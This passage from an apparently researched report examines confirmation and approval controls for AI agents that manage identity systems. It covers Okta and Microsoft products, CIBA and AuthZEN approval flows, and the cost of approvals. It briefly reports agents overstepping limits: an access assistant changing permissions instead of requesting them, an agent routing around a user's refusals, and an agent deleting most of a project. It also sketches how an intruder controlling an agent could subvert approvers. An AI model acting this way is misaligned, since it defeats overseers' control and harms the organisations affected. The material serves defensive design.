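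The sign-in page has the same problem. The server requests confirmation before deleting a customised page, a step that only restores Okta's default. The tool that publishes a new page isn't marked for confirmation, even though employees type their passwords into that page and an altered version could send those passwords to an intruder.

Okta's trigger is therefore a version of the reversibility criterion and, as described earlier, misses actions that give someone more power. The README lists no tool for resetting a password, removing an authenticator or directly assigning an administrator role. Of the help-desk agent's other five actions, Okta asks for confirmation before deactivating or deleting an account, but not before reading logs, adding a user to a group or editing a sign-in policy. Of those last three, the earlier help-desk policy allowed only reading logs without confirmation.

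An administrator can close some of these gaps with scopes, which are named permissions that Okta grants to the server. The server hides any tool whose scope is missing and checks the scope again before each call. Withholding a scope therefore works as a coarse deny rule. For example, the scope for managing groups covers creating, editing and deleting groups and adding and removing members, so an administrator can't let the agent remove members without also letting it add them. Finer rules have to come from the client or a gateway. An ask rule on the tool that adds users to groups would be a sensible start.

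### What Okta documents for its managed server

In August 2026 Okta opened early access to a managed MCP server, which it runs in its own cloud. Okta recommends this server for help-desk teams, IT administrators and automated workflows, and the open-source server for developers who are testing code. Organizations are therefore more likely to use the managed server for everyday identity work, but Okta's documentation for it doesn't describe a built-in confirmation prompt.

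Okta's overview describes how the server handles a client's request. The server verifies the user's session, checks the scopes, validates the inputs, calls the relevant Okta interface and returns a shortened response. Validation rejects unexpected fields and invalid values, and the server strips out characters that could inject commands. These checks stop malformed requests, but a well-formed request to deactivate the wrong person's account would pass them all.

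Okta leaves confirmation to the administrator. Its *Best practices* advises administrators to treat changes as drafts for review, start with read-only requests and confirm irreversible actions before proceeding. This is good advice, but it relies on the administrator's habits rather than on software that holds the call until someone confirms it.

An example in Okta's *User management* shows that a person may have little chance to review an agent's actions. In a single prompt, an administrator asks the agent to create an account for a new manager, assign an employee to him, deactivate a leftover test account and then delete it permanently. Okta describes the agent rereading the affected records to verify each change, but mentions no pause before the deletion. If the agent had chosen the wrong account, this check would happen only after that account had been permanently deleted.

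On 11 November 2026, Okta (2026) also gave the managed server new tools to suspend and unlock users, reset their authentication factors and manage group rules, which automate group membership. A factor reset removes a user's authenticators, an action that the earlier help-desk policy held for approval or refused. Okta's *Group management* also lists adding users to groups, and Okta's launch announcement promotes bulk updates from a single prompt. The server accepts up to 100 requests a minute from each organisation. At one account per request, an agent could deactivate the accounts of all 300 employees at a small firm in three minutes.

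A prompt may still appear even though none is described, and a client may ask for confirmation itself. But the managed server makes client rules harder to write because it bundles many actions into each tool. In Okta's published tool list, for example, "manage_user" can look up, update or delete a user. A client rule based only on the tool's name must either hold every lookup for confirmation or let deletions through without it. To treat them differently, the rule has to check the action inside the call, which Claude Code's settings files cannot do for MCP tools.

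Scopes also limit what can be done through the managed server. Okta explains that even a super administrator can't change a policy through it if the client's scopes are all read-only. An organisation can therefore use Okta's documented controls to allow or deny whole areas of work, but it has to build the step that asks a person to confirm an action itself.

Okta also warns against connecting both of its servers to the same client, because overlapping tools can confuse the model. This setup is a security risk too, because an agent could deactivate a user through the managed server without triggering the open-source server's prompt.

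### How Microsoft's agent changes sign-in policies

Microsoft's Conditional Access Optimization Agent has the narrower job of looking for gaps in sign-in policies, including people whom no policy covers. Conditional Access is the part of Entra ID that holds these policies, such as a requirement that administrators give a second proof of identity.

The agent normally runs every 24 hours. According to Microsoft, it scans existing policies and the users, applications and agent identities that appeared in the past day. It looks for gaps and for similar policies it could combine, and checks its earlier suggestions to avoid repeating them. If it finds something new, it considers any instructions the organisation has written, then either creates a new policy in report-only mode or suggests a change to an existing one.

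The agent changes an existing policy only if an administrator explicitly approves the change. This rule covers far more than Okta's prompt does because it applies to every edit. Exempting a group of people from a policy requires approval, as does switching the policy off.

Microsoft also chooses approvers differently, by role, so being the person in the chat is not enough. Only a Conditional Access Administrator or a Security Administrator can act on a suggestion, while people with either of two read-only roles can view it but not approve it. The agent has its own identity, and Microsoft lists its permissions as reviewing the policy configuration, creating new policies in report-only mode and suggesting changes that require approval. Microsoft's agent for access reviews similarly saves recommendations under its own identity but submits final decisions under the reviewer's.

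Administrators can approve with one click, so what they review beforehand matters a great deal. For new policies, report-only mode is more useful than a description because it records what the policy would have done without enforcing it.

### Report-only mode, between allow and ask

In report-only mode, the identity system checks real sign-ins against a new policy and logs what the policy would have done, but does not enforce it. If the earlier policy, which required passkeys before staff had any, ran in this mode, everyone could keep working, and the log would fill with sign-ins the policy would have blocked.

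Report-only mode therefore falls between allow and ask. The agent can create the policy without waiting for anyone, as under an allow rule, but the policy doesn't affect access until a person enables it, as under an ask rule. By then the administrator can consult a log of the policy's likely effects, which is much easier to judge than a list of settings. This should raise the catch rate in the earlier calculation for policies that are too strict. Microsoft's documentation for the agent gives no figures on how often administrators reject a bad policy after seeing the log.

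Treating new and existing policies differently fits how Conditional Access works. A sign-in must satisfy every policy that applies to it, so a new policy can add conditions but cannot cancel those in another policy. The main danger of a new policy is locking people out, which the log shows. An edit to an existing policy can remove a condition. This locks nobody out, so the mistake may draw no complaints, and it makes sense to ask for confirmation before the edit rather than observe its effects.

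The log covers only sign-ins during the trial. The emergency account may go unused in an ordinary week, so a policy that would lock it out could look harmless for the whole trial. The agent partly compensates by looking for existing policies without exceptions, which Microsoft warns can cause lockouts. An administrator should still check the emergency account by hand before enabling a policy.

Rahul Prakash of Microsoft (2025), in *What’s New in AI for Security from Microsoft Entra?*, describes a setting for organisations that do not want an agent to create even an inactive policy without permission. It turns off automatic creation and requires an administrator to review each policy first, which moves policy creation from allow to ask. The setting suits a company whose change-control rules cover drafts, but the administrator must decide before there is a log to consult.

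Prakash also describes a phased rollout, which was in public preview in August 2025. An administrator can apply a suggested policy in five phases, starting with small, low-risk groups and expanding to larger ones. The administrator can edit the phases and timetable before the rollout starts, and the system pauses it automatically if the policy has an unexpected effect on users. Although this doesn't help the approver recognise a bad policy, it limits the harm from approving one. An overly strict policy might stop 20 people from working before the pause, instead of 2,000. The pause responds to disruption, so it would not catch a policy that fails to stop intruders.

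The same approach works for some of Okta's tools. The open-source server can write a new sign-in page to a preview area instead of publishing it, and it can create an account in a "staged" state that sends no activation email. An organisation could allow these preparatory steps and ask a person to confirm before the agent publishes the page or activates the account. Password resets and permanent deletions are harder to handle this way because they usually have no harmless trial version.

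If no administrator responds to Microsoft's agent, a new policy stays in report-only mode and an existing policy stays as it was. The suggested change is therefore not enforced, and the gap the agent found remains. For example, if the agent suggested requiring a second proof of identity from 40 new employees, they can keep signing in with only a password until an administrator acts on the suggestion.

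### The products compared

| Product | Actions that wait | Default for other changes | Approver | If nobody can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okta open-source server | Most deletions and deactivations | Run at once if the server has the scope | The person using the client | Okta's guide has the model relay the request; in the February 2026 tests, user deactivation and deletion go ahead |
| Okta managed server (early access) | None in Okta's documentation | Run after checks on permissions and inputs | None built in; Okta advises administrators to review changes themselves | Okta documents no step that would stop the change |
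| Microsoft agent, new policies | Enforcing the policy | The agent creates the policy in report-only mode | Conditional Access Administrator or Security Administrator | The policy stays in report-only mode |
| Microsoft agent, existing policies | Every change | The agent can only suggest | Conditional Access Administrator or Security Administrator | The existing policy stays as it is |

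## How does a request reach the right person, and what does a yes authorise?

Okta's open-source server sends its confirmation prompt to whoever is using the client, while Microsoft's agent waits for approval from someone who holds one of two named roles. An organisation that wants a particular person to decide needs software that can find that person, show them the action and pass on their answer in a form the identity system can check.

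Suppose Marek, who works on the help desk, tells the agent, "Priya is covering for me today. Make her a Password Administrator until six." The role would let Priya reset other people's passwords. The help-desk policy described earlier denies role grants, but Marek's company has adopted the optional exception for grants that expire within hours and have a senior administrator's approval. The agent proposes a tool call with Priya's account identifier, the role and the end time, and a gateway holds the call. Ruth, the senior administrator, is in a meeting.

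### Asking on another device

MCP elicitation can't reach Ruth, and it gives the identity system no evidence it can check. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a yes in the agent's own interface does not amount to authorization, and that software should turn that yes into a grant from an authorization server. The authorization server issues access tokens under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another. The paper, written by people at AWS, OpenAI, Okta and other companies, is an Internet-Draft, a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) that lapses after six months.

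For the question itself they suggest Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, specify. With Ruth as approver, it runs like this:

1. The agent's software sends the authorization server a request that identifies Ruth, for example by email address, and states what access it wants.
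2. The server checks the request and immediately returns a long random request ID with a lifetime, which is 120 seconds in the specification's example.
3. The server contacts Ruth on another device, usually her phone. She proves who she is, then approves or refuses.
4. The agent's software waits. It can ask the server for the result at intervals, five seconds apart by default, or the server can notify it.
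5. If Ruth approves, the software exchanges the request ID for an access token, and the ID stops working. If she refuses or the time runs out, it gets an error and no token.
6. The software uses the token to make the held call.

Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the language model any credentials, so the token should stay with the software that runs the tools.

CIBA is a final specification of the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity. It is not an IETF RFC, although some vendors' pages give it an RFC number. Products already support it, including PingOne, as described in Ping Identity's *Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication*.

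The CIBA specification's examples include a bank teller who needs to identify a customer and a shopper who authorizes a payment by phone. In both, the person who answers the request is the one whose identity or money is at stake. CIBA fits Ruth's case less well, because she is approving somebody else's request.

The agent's software names the person to ask, so an intruder who controlled that software could name a careless administrator or an accomplice. The authorization server must therefore check independently that the person it contacts may approve this grant. The resulting token also carries the access of the person who approved the request. If the request was for a broad permission such as "manage roles", Ruth's yes could let the agent use her power over every role until the token expired.

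Ruth's phone may not show her much either. CIBA has an optional "binding message", a short text that both devices display so that a person can match them. A code like the specification's example, "W4SCT", doesn't show who is getting which role, and Ruth can't compare it with the one on Marek's screen because she can't see his screen.

CIBA's optional defence against unwanted prompts has a similar problem. It is a secret "user code" that the person types into the client before the server will contact their phone. This works at a bank counter, where the customer is there to type it. But Ruth is not at Marek's computer, and if she gave him her code, he could send her prompts whenever he liked. Kasselman and colleagues concede that CIBA is poorly suited to confirmations needed in the middle of a task, and that these may need further design work.

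### Naming one action and both parties

A standard called Rich Authorization Requests can narrow what the token permits. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a structured description that a program can send with its request, including a CIBA request. For Priya's role it might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "role_assignment",
  "actions": ["add_member"],
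  "identifier": "password-administrator",
  "member": "user-4821",
  "ends": "18:00 today"
}
```

The first three field names come from the standard. The company that makes the directory would have to define the other two and decide what a "role_assignment" request may contain. The authorization server must reject a request with an unknown type or field. This matters for "ends", because a server that ignored it would make Priya an administrator indefinitely.

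The authorization server uses the description to ask for consent and attaches the approved version to the token. The directory then has to compare that version with the call it receives. If it checks only that the token is genuine, the approved details don't restrict the call.

When a description lists several values in more than one field, a yes authorises every combination of them. For example, a request that lists the actions "add" and "remove" and the locations "test directory" and "live directory" covers all four combinations. An approver who thought she was allowing only additions to the test directory and removals from the live one would also have allowed removals from the test directory and additions to the live one. Using a separate description for each intended combination avoids this, and a role grant should have one value in each field.

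The token should also show that the agent is acting for Marek. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program trades one token for another at the authorization server. According to Descope's *OAuth Token Exchange*, submitting only the user's token results in impersonation, where the new token doesn't identify the agent separately. If the program also submits its own token, the server can issue one that names both the user and the agent. The user's token can also list in advance who may exchange it. McGuinness's draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* puts the person who gives the authority and the agent that uses it in separate fields, so systems don't have to infer which is which.

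Neither of those names is Ruth's. Token Exchange records whom the agent acts for, and the server can perform the exchange without anyone confirming it, so Ruth's approval needs a separate record.

### A refusal that leads to an approver

The gateway may not know that Marek's request needs Ruth until it checks the policy. AuthZEN, another OpenID Foundation standard, defines how software such as a gateway asks a separate policy service whether someone may perform an action. The answer is allow or deny. In June 2026 the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced a working group draft for cases where the answer is, in effect, "not yet". McGuinness (2026), in *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile*, describes this exchange:

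1. The gateway asks the policy service whether the agent, acting for Marek, may add Priya to the role.
2. The policy service returns a denial. It adds that an approval could change the result, and gives a deadline for requesting one and data that ties the request to this denial.
3. The gateway sends the request to an approval service, which returns a handle for it and finds an approver.
4. The agent can store the handle and do other work, for days if necessary.
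5. If Ruth approves, the gateway submits its original question again with a reference to her approval.
6. The policy service evaluates the question afresh under its current rules. The gateway runs the call only if the result is now allow.

McGuinness, in *Authorization Denied Is No Longer Enough*, calls this "deny, but escalate". The first denial never permits anything, and Ruth's approval alone doesn't either. If the security team suspends Priya's account ten minutes after Ruth says yes, a policy that checks for suspension will refuse the grant at the second evaluation.

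Supporters also expect agents to respond differently to a refusal if they have a proper way to seek approval. In the OpenID Foundation's announcement, Nick Davis of Okta says that agents currently work around policy boundaries in increasingly complex ways, but he gives no figures. Vuppala's access assistant had an approved route and still tried to change permissions instead of filing a request, so the restriction on the agent's own credentials must still be enforced.

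Approvals under the draft usually cover a class of future actions, which needs care on an identity system. In McGuinness's example, an agent asks to use one search tool in a customer database, and one approval from its owner covers that whole class of tools for seven days. This spares people many questions, but a similar approval for "role assignments" would let the agent appoint administrators for a week. Role grants should stay within the default scope, which applies when nobody records a wider or narrower one. It covers only the original combination of subject, action and resource, plus any context that the policy service has marked as relevant.

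The draft also allows the approval service to rely on a person, fixed rules, a risk score or another language model, so an "approved" status doesn't prove that a human took part. An organisation that wants human approval has to require it in the approval service's own rules.

### A challenge from the identity system

A gateway can only hold the calls that pass through it. In another draft, *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), the system that owns the resource requires the approval. The first version appeared in June 2026 as an individual proposal to the IETF.

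Under this draft, the directory would receive the agent's call, determine that the role grant needs specific approval and return a signed challenge. The challenge describes the operation in Rich Authorization Requests format and includes a reason and a transaction number. The agent passes the challenge unchanged to a client, which checks the signature and forwards it to the authorization server. That server determines under its own policy who must approve, contacts Ruth and, if she agrees, issues a token with the same transaction number. The server may narrow the approved operation but must not widen it. The agent then repeats its call with the token, and the directory checks that the token matches.

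In the draft's example of a £5,000 payment, the challenge lasts five minutes and the token lasts two. The agent can't alter the description without invalidating the signature. Any summary the agent writes is advisory, and neither the client nor the authorization server may rely on it when deciding or choosing what to display.

The draft has the same weakness as elicitation, since older software may not understand the challenge. A directory may send the challenge only if the agent has signalled support or the directory already knows that the client supports it. Otherwise, the directory should refuse the role grant.

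| Mechanism | Who selects the approver | What a yes produces | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIBA | The requesting software names a person | A token for that person's access, as broad as the request | Final specification, 2021 |
| AuthZEN approval profile | The approval service | An approval that the policy service considers in a new evaluation | Working group draft, June 2026 |
| OAuth transaction challenge | The authorization server | A short-lived token for one operation | Individual draft, June 2026 |

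The transaction challenge fits Priya's role best, because the directory itself describes the action and checks the result. But the challenge is still a first draft, so a company can't rely on it yet. For now, the company can use CIBA with a Rich Authorization Request if its directory can define and enforce a type for role grants. Otherwise the gateway has to keep the working credential, store the approved parameters and compare them with the call before it runs.

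### What makes an approval valid

Ruth should see the action that the directory will carry out. Her screen might read "Add Priya Nair, Help Desk, to Password Administrator until 18:00. Requested by Marek Novak through the help-desk agent." The approval service should use the identifiers in the held call to look up those names in the directory. If the agent supplied the text, the screen could show one Priya while the call promoted a different one. The screen can also show a reason, such as "urgent, desk unstaffed", labelled as written by the agent.

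The software then has to bind the yes to those parameters. One method in McGuinness's draft ties the approval request to the denial with a hash, a short fingerprint of the subject, action, resource and relevant context. The policy service computes the hash when it denies the action, and the approval service recomputes it from the approval request it receives. If one character in Priya's identifier has changed, the hashes differ and the approval service rejects the request.

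A hash protects only the fields that go into it. Suppose a developer describes the resource as "Password Administrator" and the action as "add member", and puts Priya's identifier in the surrounding context. Under the draft, the hash includes context only if the policy service has marked it as relevant. Without that mark, an approval to add Priya would also cover adding anyone else. The identifier belongs in the description of the action or resource, which the hash always includes.

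Any change to the parameters should start a new request, even one that seems to reduce the access, such as an earlier end time. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that no general method can tell whether one authorization description covers more than another. The answer depends on what each field means in each system. A parameter's meaning can also change while its value stays the same. If someone gives the Password Administrator role the power to remove authenticators after Ruth has approved, Priya would receive more than Ruth saw. Including the role's version number in the approved parameters would let the system detect the change.

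Each approval should work only once, even though adding Priya to a role twice has the same result as adding her once. Suppose the security team removes her at 14:20 after a suspicious login. If the approval still works at 14:30, the agent can put her back without asking anyone. CIBA's request ID works only once, but the resulting token can be used for many calls. Rosomakho and colleagues recommend single-use tokens for high-impact operations, which means the directory must keep a record of the tokens it has already accepted. McGuinness's draft requires approvals to expire but allows reuse until then, so the approval service would have to cancel Ruth's approval after the first successful grant.

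Three time limits apply to Priya's role. Ruth might have ten minutes to answer, the agent two minutes to use her approval, and Priya until 18:00 to use the role. The role doesn't end when the approval expires, so the directory needs its own end time for the membership. Server clocks also differ slightly, so McGuinness suggests a tolerance of 30 seconds and advises against more than 60, which would be half of a two-minute approval.

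If Ruth never answers, the request should expire and the role grant should not run. CIBA and both drafts treat an expired request this way, and McGuinness adds that the gateway should block the action when it can't find out the request's status. Marek then has to find another approver or ask an administrator to make the change by hand.

Finally, the yes should come from a person. A click doesn't prove that it did, because an agent that can operate Marek's browser can also click a button in it. A passkey makes it much harder for an agent to approve its own request. Ruth unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint or PIN, and her device then signs a random value from the server. An agent that controls only her mouse and keyboard can't supply the fingerprint, but it might type a PIN it had captured. A passkey on a separate phone is therefore safer than one on the computer where the agent runs.

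Kasselman and colleagues recommend passkeys for the sign-in at which a user first delegates access to an agent. Ruth needs to use one when she approves a request, because a session she opened at 9 a.m. doesn't show who pressed "Approve" at 1 p.m. CIBA partly supports this. The software can request a particular strength of authentication, but the authorization server decides which to use, and the token it returns can state the level that Ruth's sign-in met. A product that supports CIBA may therefore still accept just a tap on a notification, so the buyer should test what it accepts for role grants.

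An ordinary passkey signature does not cover the words on the screen, but the server can use the approved parameters to derive the value Ruth signs, which ties her signature to this request in the log. Malware on her phone could still show her different text, and her fingerprint does not show that she read the request.

### Who should answer

Marek, the agent's owner and Ruth would each catch different mistakes.

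| Approver | Can notice | Is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Marek, who made the request | The agent picked the wrong Priya or the wrong role | His own bad judgement, or an intruder using his account |
| The agent's owner, who set it up | The agent is doing work it was never meant to do | Whether Priya is really covering the desk |
| Ruth, a second administrator | Priya should not hold this role, or the company has safer cover | What Marek meant, unless she asks him |

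Marek's confirmation may be enough for a password reset if he has verified the caller, but not for an administrator role, because he would be approving his own request. McGuinness's draft requires the approval service to check that an approver is eligible, including any limits on self-approval, before it reports an approval. An answer from an ineligible person does not count unless local policy explicitly allows and records the exception.

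Agents make self-approval easy to overlook. If the agent calls the directory under its own account, the log shows a request from "helpdesk-agent" and an approval from Marek, which looks like two parties even though Marek also started the task. The approval service has to compare the approver with the human at the start of the chain, which is a practical reason to record both agent and user in the token. McGuinness requires the service to verify the whole claimed chain against the caller's credentials, since the agent's software could otherwise claim to be acting for someone else.

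The comparison should also cover Priya, who gains from the grant. It should compare people rather than accounts, since many administrators have one account for email and another for privileged work. A rule that only checks for two different account names would let Marek approve from his second account.

Some companies will want both Marek and Ruth to confirm. Marek can check that the agent understood him, and Ruth can check that the grant is acceptable. If two reviewers refuse harmful requests at rates h₁ and h₂, and their mistakes are independent, the share that at least one of them refuses is

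1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂).

Two reviewers who each catch 60% of bad requests would together catch 84%. But if each wrongly refuses 5% of good requests, together they would refuse almost 10%. If both receive a request at once, it takes as long as the slower reviewer takes.

Two approvers' mistakes are rarely independent. If Marek and Ruth both rely on the agent's explanation, a convincing lie can fool them both, and Ruth may approve quickly because she assumes Marek has checked. Dual approval is most useful when the second person has another source of information. Ruth could look at the staff rota, or phone Marek on a number she already has. These checks are worth the effort for administrator roles and sign-in policies, which change rarely, but would be excessive for ordinary groups.

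Emergencies make all of these rules harder to follow. The AuthZEN draft lets a request carry an "emergency" flag but treats it only as a signal. McGuinness recommends a written justification, the shortest practical access, a notice to the owners or security staff, and a review afterwards. An agent shouldn't be able to bypass Ruth by setting this flag, because attackers would plant text in help-desk tickets to pass off their requests as emergencies.

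### Keeping the approver out of the agent's reach

Ruth's approval protects the company only while she controls her account. If the agent can reset her password and enrol a new passkey for her, an intruder who controls the agent can sign in as Ruth and approve the next request. That approval would pass the approval service's checks for an eligible approver, a valid signature and matching parameters.

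There are less obvious ways to change who approves a request. CIBA sends the request to a device registered to Ruth, so changing her registered phone could redirect it. Many companies send requests to the requester's manager, who is often listed in a directory field. An agent with a general "update user" tool could name an intruder's account as Marek's manager, and Marek's next request would then go to that account without any change to the approval rules. The agent could also edit the rule that sends role grants to Ruth or, as in the "IT Approvals" example, add an account to the approvers' group.

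An ask rule is a poor defence against these actions because one mistaken yes would give the intruder control of every later answer. The help-desk policy already denies resetting approvers' passwords, removing their authenticators and adding members to their group. It should also deny enrolling new passkeys or phones for approvers, changing the directory fields that select an approver, editing the approval rules, and any access to the keys that sign challenges and approvals, since whoever holds those keys can forge both.

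Deny rules in the agent's own software are not enough if the agent's account still has the permissions, because another tool might use them. Separate custody is stronger because it gives the agent's account no rights over the approvers. On Entra ID, a company can put approvers in the protected kind of group described earlier, so that most administrator roles can't reset their passwords. It can keep the approval rules in a system that the agent can read but not change. It can also keep the approvers' accounts in a different directory, though it then has to run two.

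If Ruth loses her phone, another senior administrator can reset her passkey by hand after checking in person that it is Ruth. The agent should have no part in the reset. An administrator who can reset Ruth's passkey can also sign in as her, so that administrator's account needs the same protection as hers.

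## What do confirmations cost, and how do people avoid them?

Ruth has to look at her phone during a meeting before Priya can cover the help desk. The earlier calculation of when asking is worthwhile combined four downsides of asking into a single term, c: the time the approver spends on the request, the interruption to their other work, the agent's idle time, and the harm done while an urgent action waits.

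### Four costs in one request

For one request, the costs add up to

c = w·(t + s) + (k + r)·d.

Ruth spends t minutes reading and answering the request and s minutes getting back into her other work, and each minute of her time is worth w. Her answer comes d minutes after the request. Each minute of that delay costs k because the agent is idle and does r of harm because the action hasn't been taken. If Ruth first sees the request after 40 minutes and answers in 30 seconds, a clearer screen could save her a few seconds, but only a faster way to reach her would shorten the delay by much.

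Approvers take longer to answer when they have more to read. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each approve or refuse 12 actions that an agent proposed in email, cloud documents and procurement. The median decision took 16.3 seconds when the prompt gave only a short description of the action, and 23.4 seconds when it also showed the exact parameters. Adding the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps raised the median to 38.6 seconds. Organising the same facts around the action's consequence lowered it to 33.2 seconds. Volunteers who saw either of these last two versions also reported a much heavier workload than those who saw only the short description.

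These volunteers had no other work to return to, so the figures exclude time lost to interruption. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says developers face dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day, often in the middle of projects. If each decision also breaks their concentration for a minute, they lose more time to the interruptions than to answering.

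In the coding sessions that *TraceLab* (2026) analysed, agents spent 92.3% of elapsed time waiting for the user's next message, or 64.3% when the analysis capped each wait at an hour. These waits can include nights and time spent reading results, so the figures do not measure how much time permission prompts take.

Waiting for confirmation often does little harm. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 deployed agents in detail. Only five had to respond in real time, and seven worked with human reviewers on a relaxed schedule. An agent preparing accounts for next week's new employees can also wait until morning. Waiting becomes harmful when somebody can misuse an account in the meantime.

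### How users of coding agents avoid prompts

As of June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule by hand that let some shell commands run without confirmation, according to Anthropic's usage data. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules are very broad. According to Anthropic, 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which can run whatever program the model writes. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. About half of the rule writers gave the agent a way around most later prompts if the percentages cover only them, and nearly all did if the percentages cover all active users.

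In addition, 62% of users had either used bypass mode, which turns off every permission prompt, or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. Someone who stops the prompts for one test command gives up much less oversight than someone who uses bypass mode. Bypass mode was common, since 25% of interactive sessions started in it. Heavy users have more influence on that figure because it is a share of sessions.

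Identity administrators can avoid confirmations in similar ways. To stop prompts about lookups, an administrator might allow the "manage_user" tool on Okta's managed server, but this also allows deletions, much as a programmer who allows Python allows everything Python can do. An administrator who dislikes the prompts on Okta's open-source server could switch to the managed one, whose documentation describes no prompts.

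To reduce confirmations, Anthropic offers auto mode, which replaces most prompts with a permission classifier, a model that judges each proposed action. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, so they cannot bypass the classifier.

Among Anthropic's business customers, users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposals to merge code into a project. Anthropic cites this as a benefit of fewer interruptions but does not explain how it made the comparison. At the time, business customers had to opt in to auto mode. Those who already gave agents long tasks had the most reason to do so, and they might have submitted more pull requests anyway. Programmers can also split the same work into more pull requests. A trial that assigned auto mode at random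 would correct for differences in who chooses it, but not for changes in how programmers split their work.

A count of completed changes would be an even worse measure on an identity system, because an agent that adds 25% more people to groups might be clearing a backlog or giving out access that nobody needs.

### What the file-damage reports show

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied what can happen when people stop reviewing agents' actions. "YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent run without confirmation prompts. They collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to define the categories, then had an agent label all 290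 and checked its work.

User review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the action would do. At least six reports fall into both groups. An example of an uninformative prompt is one that asks the user to approve running "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but whose effects depend entirely on the code in the file.

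Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. This is plausible, because someone who learns nothing from a prompt has little reason to read the next one. But we can't tell from the reports how much automatic approval raises the risk, because people rarely file a report when an unattended session goes well. Most of the damage also had other causes. Model errors contributed to 168 reports, and failures in the agent software contributed to 218.

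One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could delete duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. An identity administrator could make the same mistake by adding a rule that lets an agent remove group members during a reorganisation and forgetting to delete the rule afterwards.

Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that showed when they noticed it. Administrators would probably take longer to notice many identity errors, because excess access doesn't visibly break anything.

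### Why people approve

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default.

Speed was one reason. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and said this defeated the purpose of using an agent. Another described having three hours to deliver a piece of work, reading none of it, and shipping it once it passed a test. Familiarity also made people less attentive. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests, and 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful over time.

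Some approvals were more considered. Several interviewees paid less attention when the agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do, and 82.2% of respondents were more willing to approve actions there. 57.0% were also more willing if they had experience with the tool or trusted its vendor.

Refusing requests could also be frustrating. After one interviewee refused several, the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether that approach complied with the refusals.

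A log records the same "yes" whether the person trusted the agent, relied on the sandbox or was in a hurry. Salerno and colleagues therefore argue that software should not treat repeated approval as evidence that a person wants the same decision automated. Suppose Marek approves 50 group additions on a busy Monday just to clear the queue. A system that learns from his answers might start allowing such additions without asking. A rule he wrote on a quiet day, after seeing which groups it covered, would be much better evidence of what he wants.

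The study relies on self-reports from volunteers recruited through professional contacts and online communities, so its percentages may not hold for programmers in general, let alone for identity administrators. Programmers can often undo an agent's work with version control, but a directory has no equivalent for many changes. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges. An administrator who handles privilege changes all day may stop doing so, because such requests no longer stand out.

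### When thirty people leave at once

Suppose a company closes a regional office and asks its agent to remove the access of 30 employees. One person may have accounts in many systems. Microsoft lists eight where its security software can act on the accounts of a single identity, including Entra ID, Okta, Google Workspace and Salesforce. If each employee has accounts in four systems, and the agent needs one tool call to disable each account and another to end its open sessions, that makes eight calls per person. Removing each person from five groups brings this to 13 calls per person, or 390 in total.

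Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took 16.3 seconds with a short prompt. At that rate, answering 390 requests would take an hour and three-quarters, and at 38.6 seconds each it would take more than four hours. A real administrator would speed up after the first few dozen and would then be more likely to approve a mistake. For example, if one of the 30 people is moving to another office rather than leaving, the 13 requests about that person look just like the other 377.

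The administrator may also choose "don't ask again" partway through, and that choice may still apply after the batch is finished. Writing rules in advance takes time too. In Yan's study, standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but people's total time, including setting up the rules, was not reliably lower. The earlier help-desk policy lets the agent deactivate an account without asking if personnel records show that its owner has left. It would suit a company that offboards people every week and can reuse the rule.

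Delay matters more for a few of the 30 than for the rest. An ordinary employee who left on good terms will probably do no harm if their account stays open until the afternoon. A dismissed administrator might, so the agent should send requests about administrators like that first instead of working through the list alphabetically.

### When an intruder is already signed in

When an account has been hijacked, the harm from waiting for confirmation can outweigh all the other drawbacks of asking. Microsoft describes a June 2025 attack on a public-sector organisation. The intruder broke into a web server and within 24 hours used a privileged account to copy the credentials stored in the organisation's directory. That was the account's first malicious action, so disabling the account afterwards could not protect those credentials.

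Microsoft's security software, Defender, can act in such cases without human confirmation. Its automatic attack disruption combines signals from devices, email, applications and identity systems to identify the accounts and devices the intruder controls, then contains them. According to Microsoft's documentation, it can disable a user's account in Entra ID or in Active Directory, the directory that many companies run on their own servers. Support for Okta is in preview. Defender automatically takes actions from a short defensive list, unlike an AI agent that carries out an administrator's instructions.

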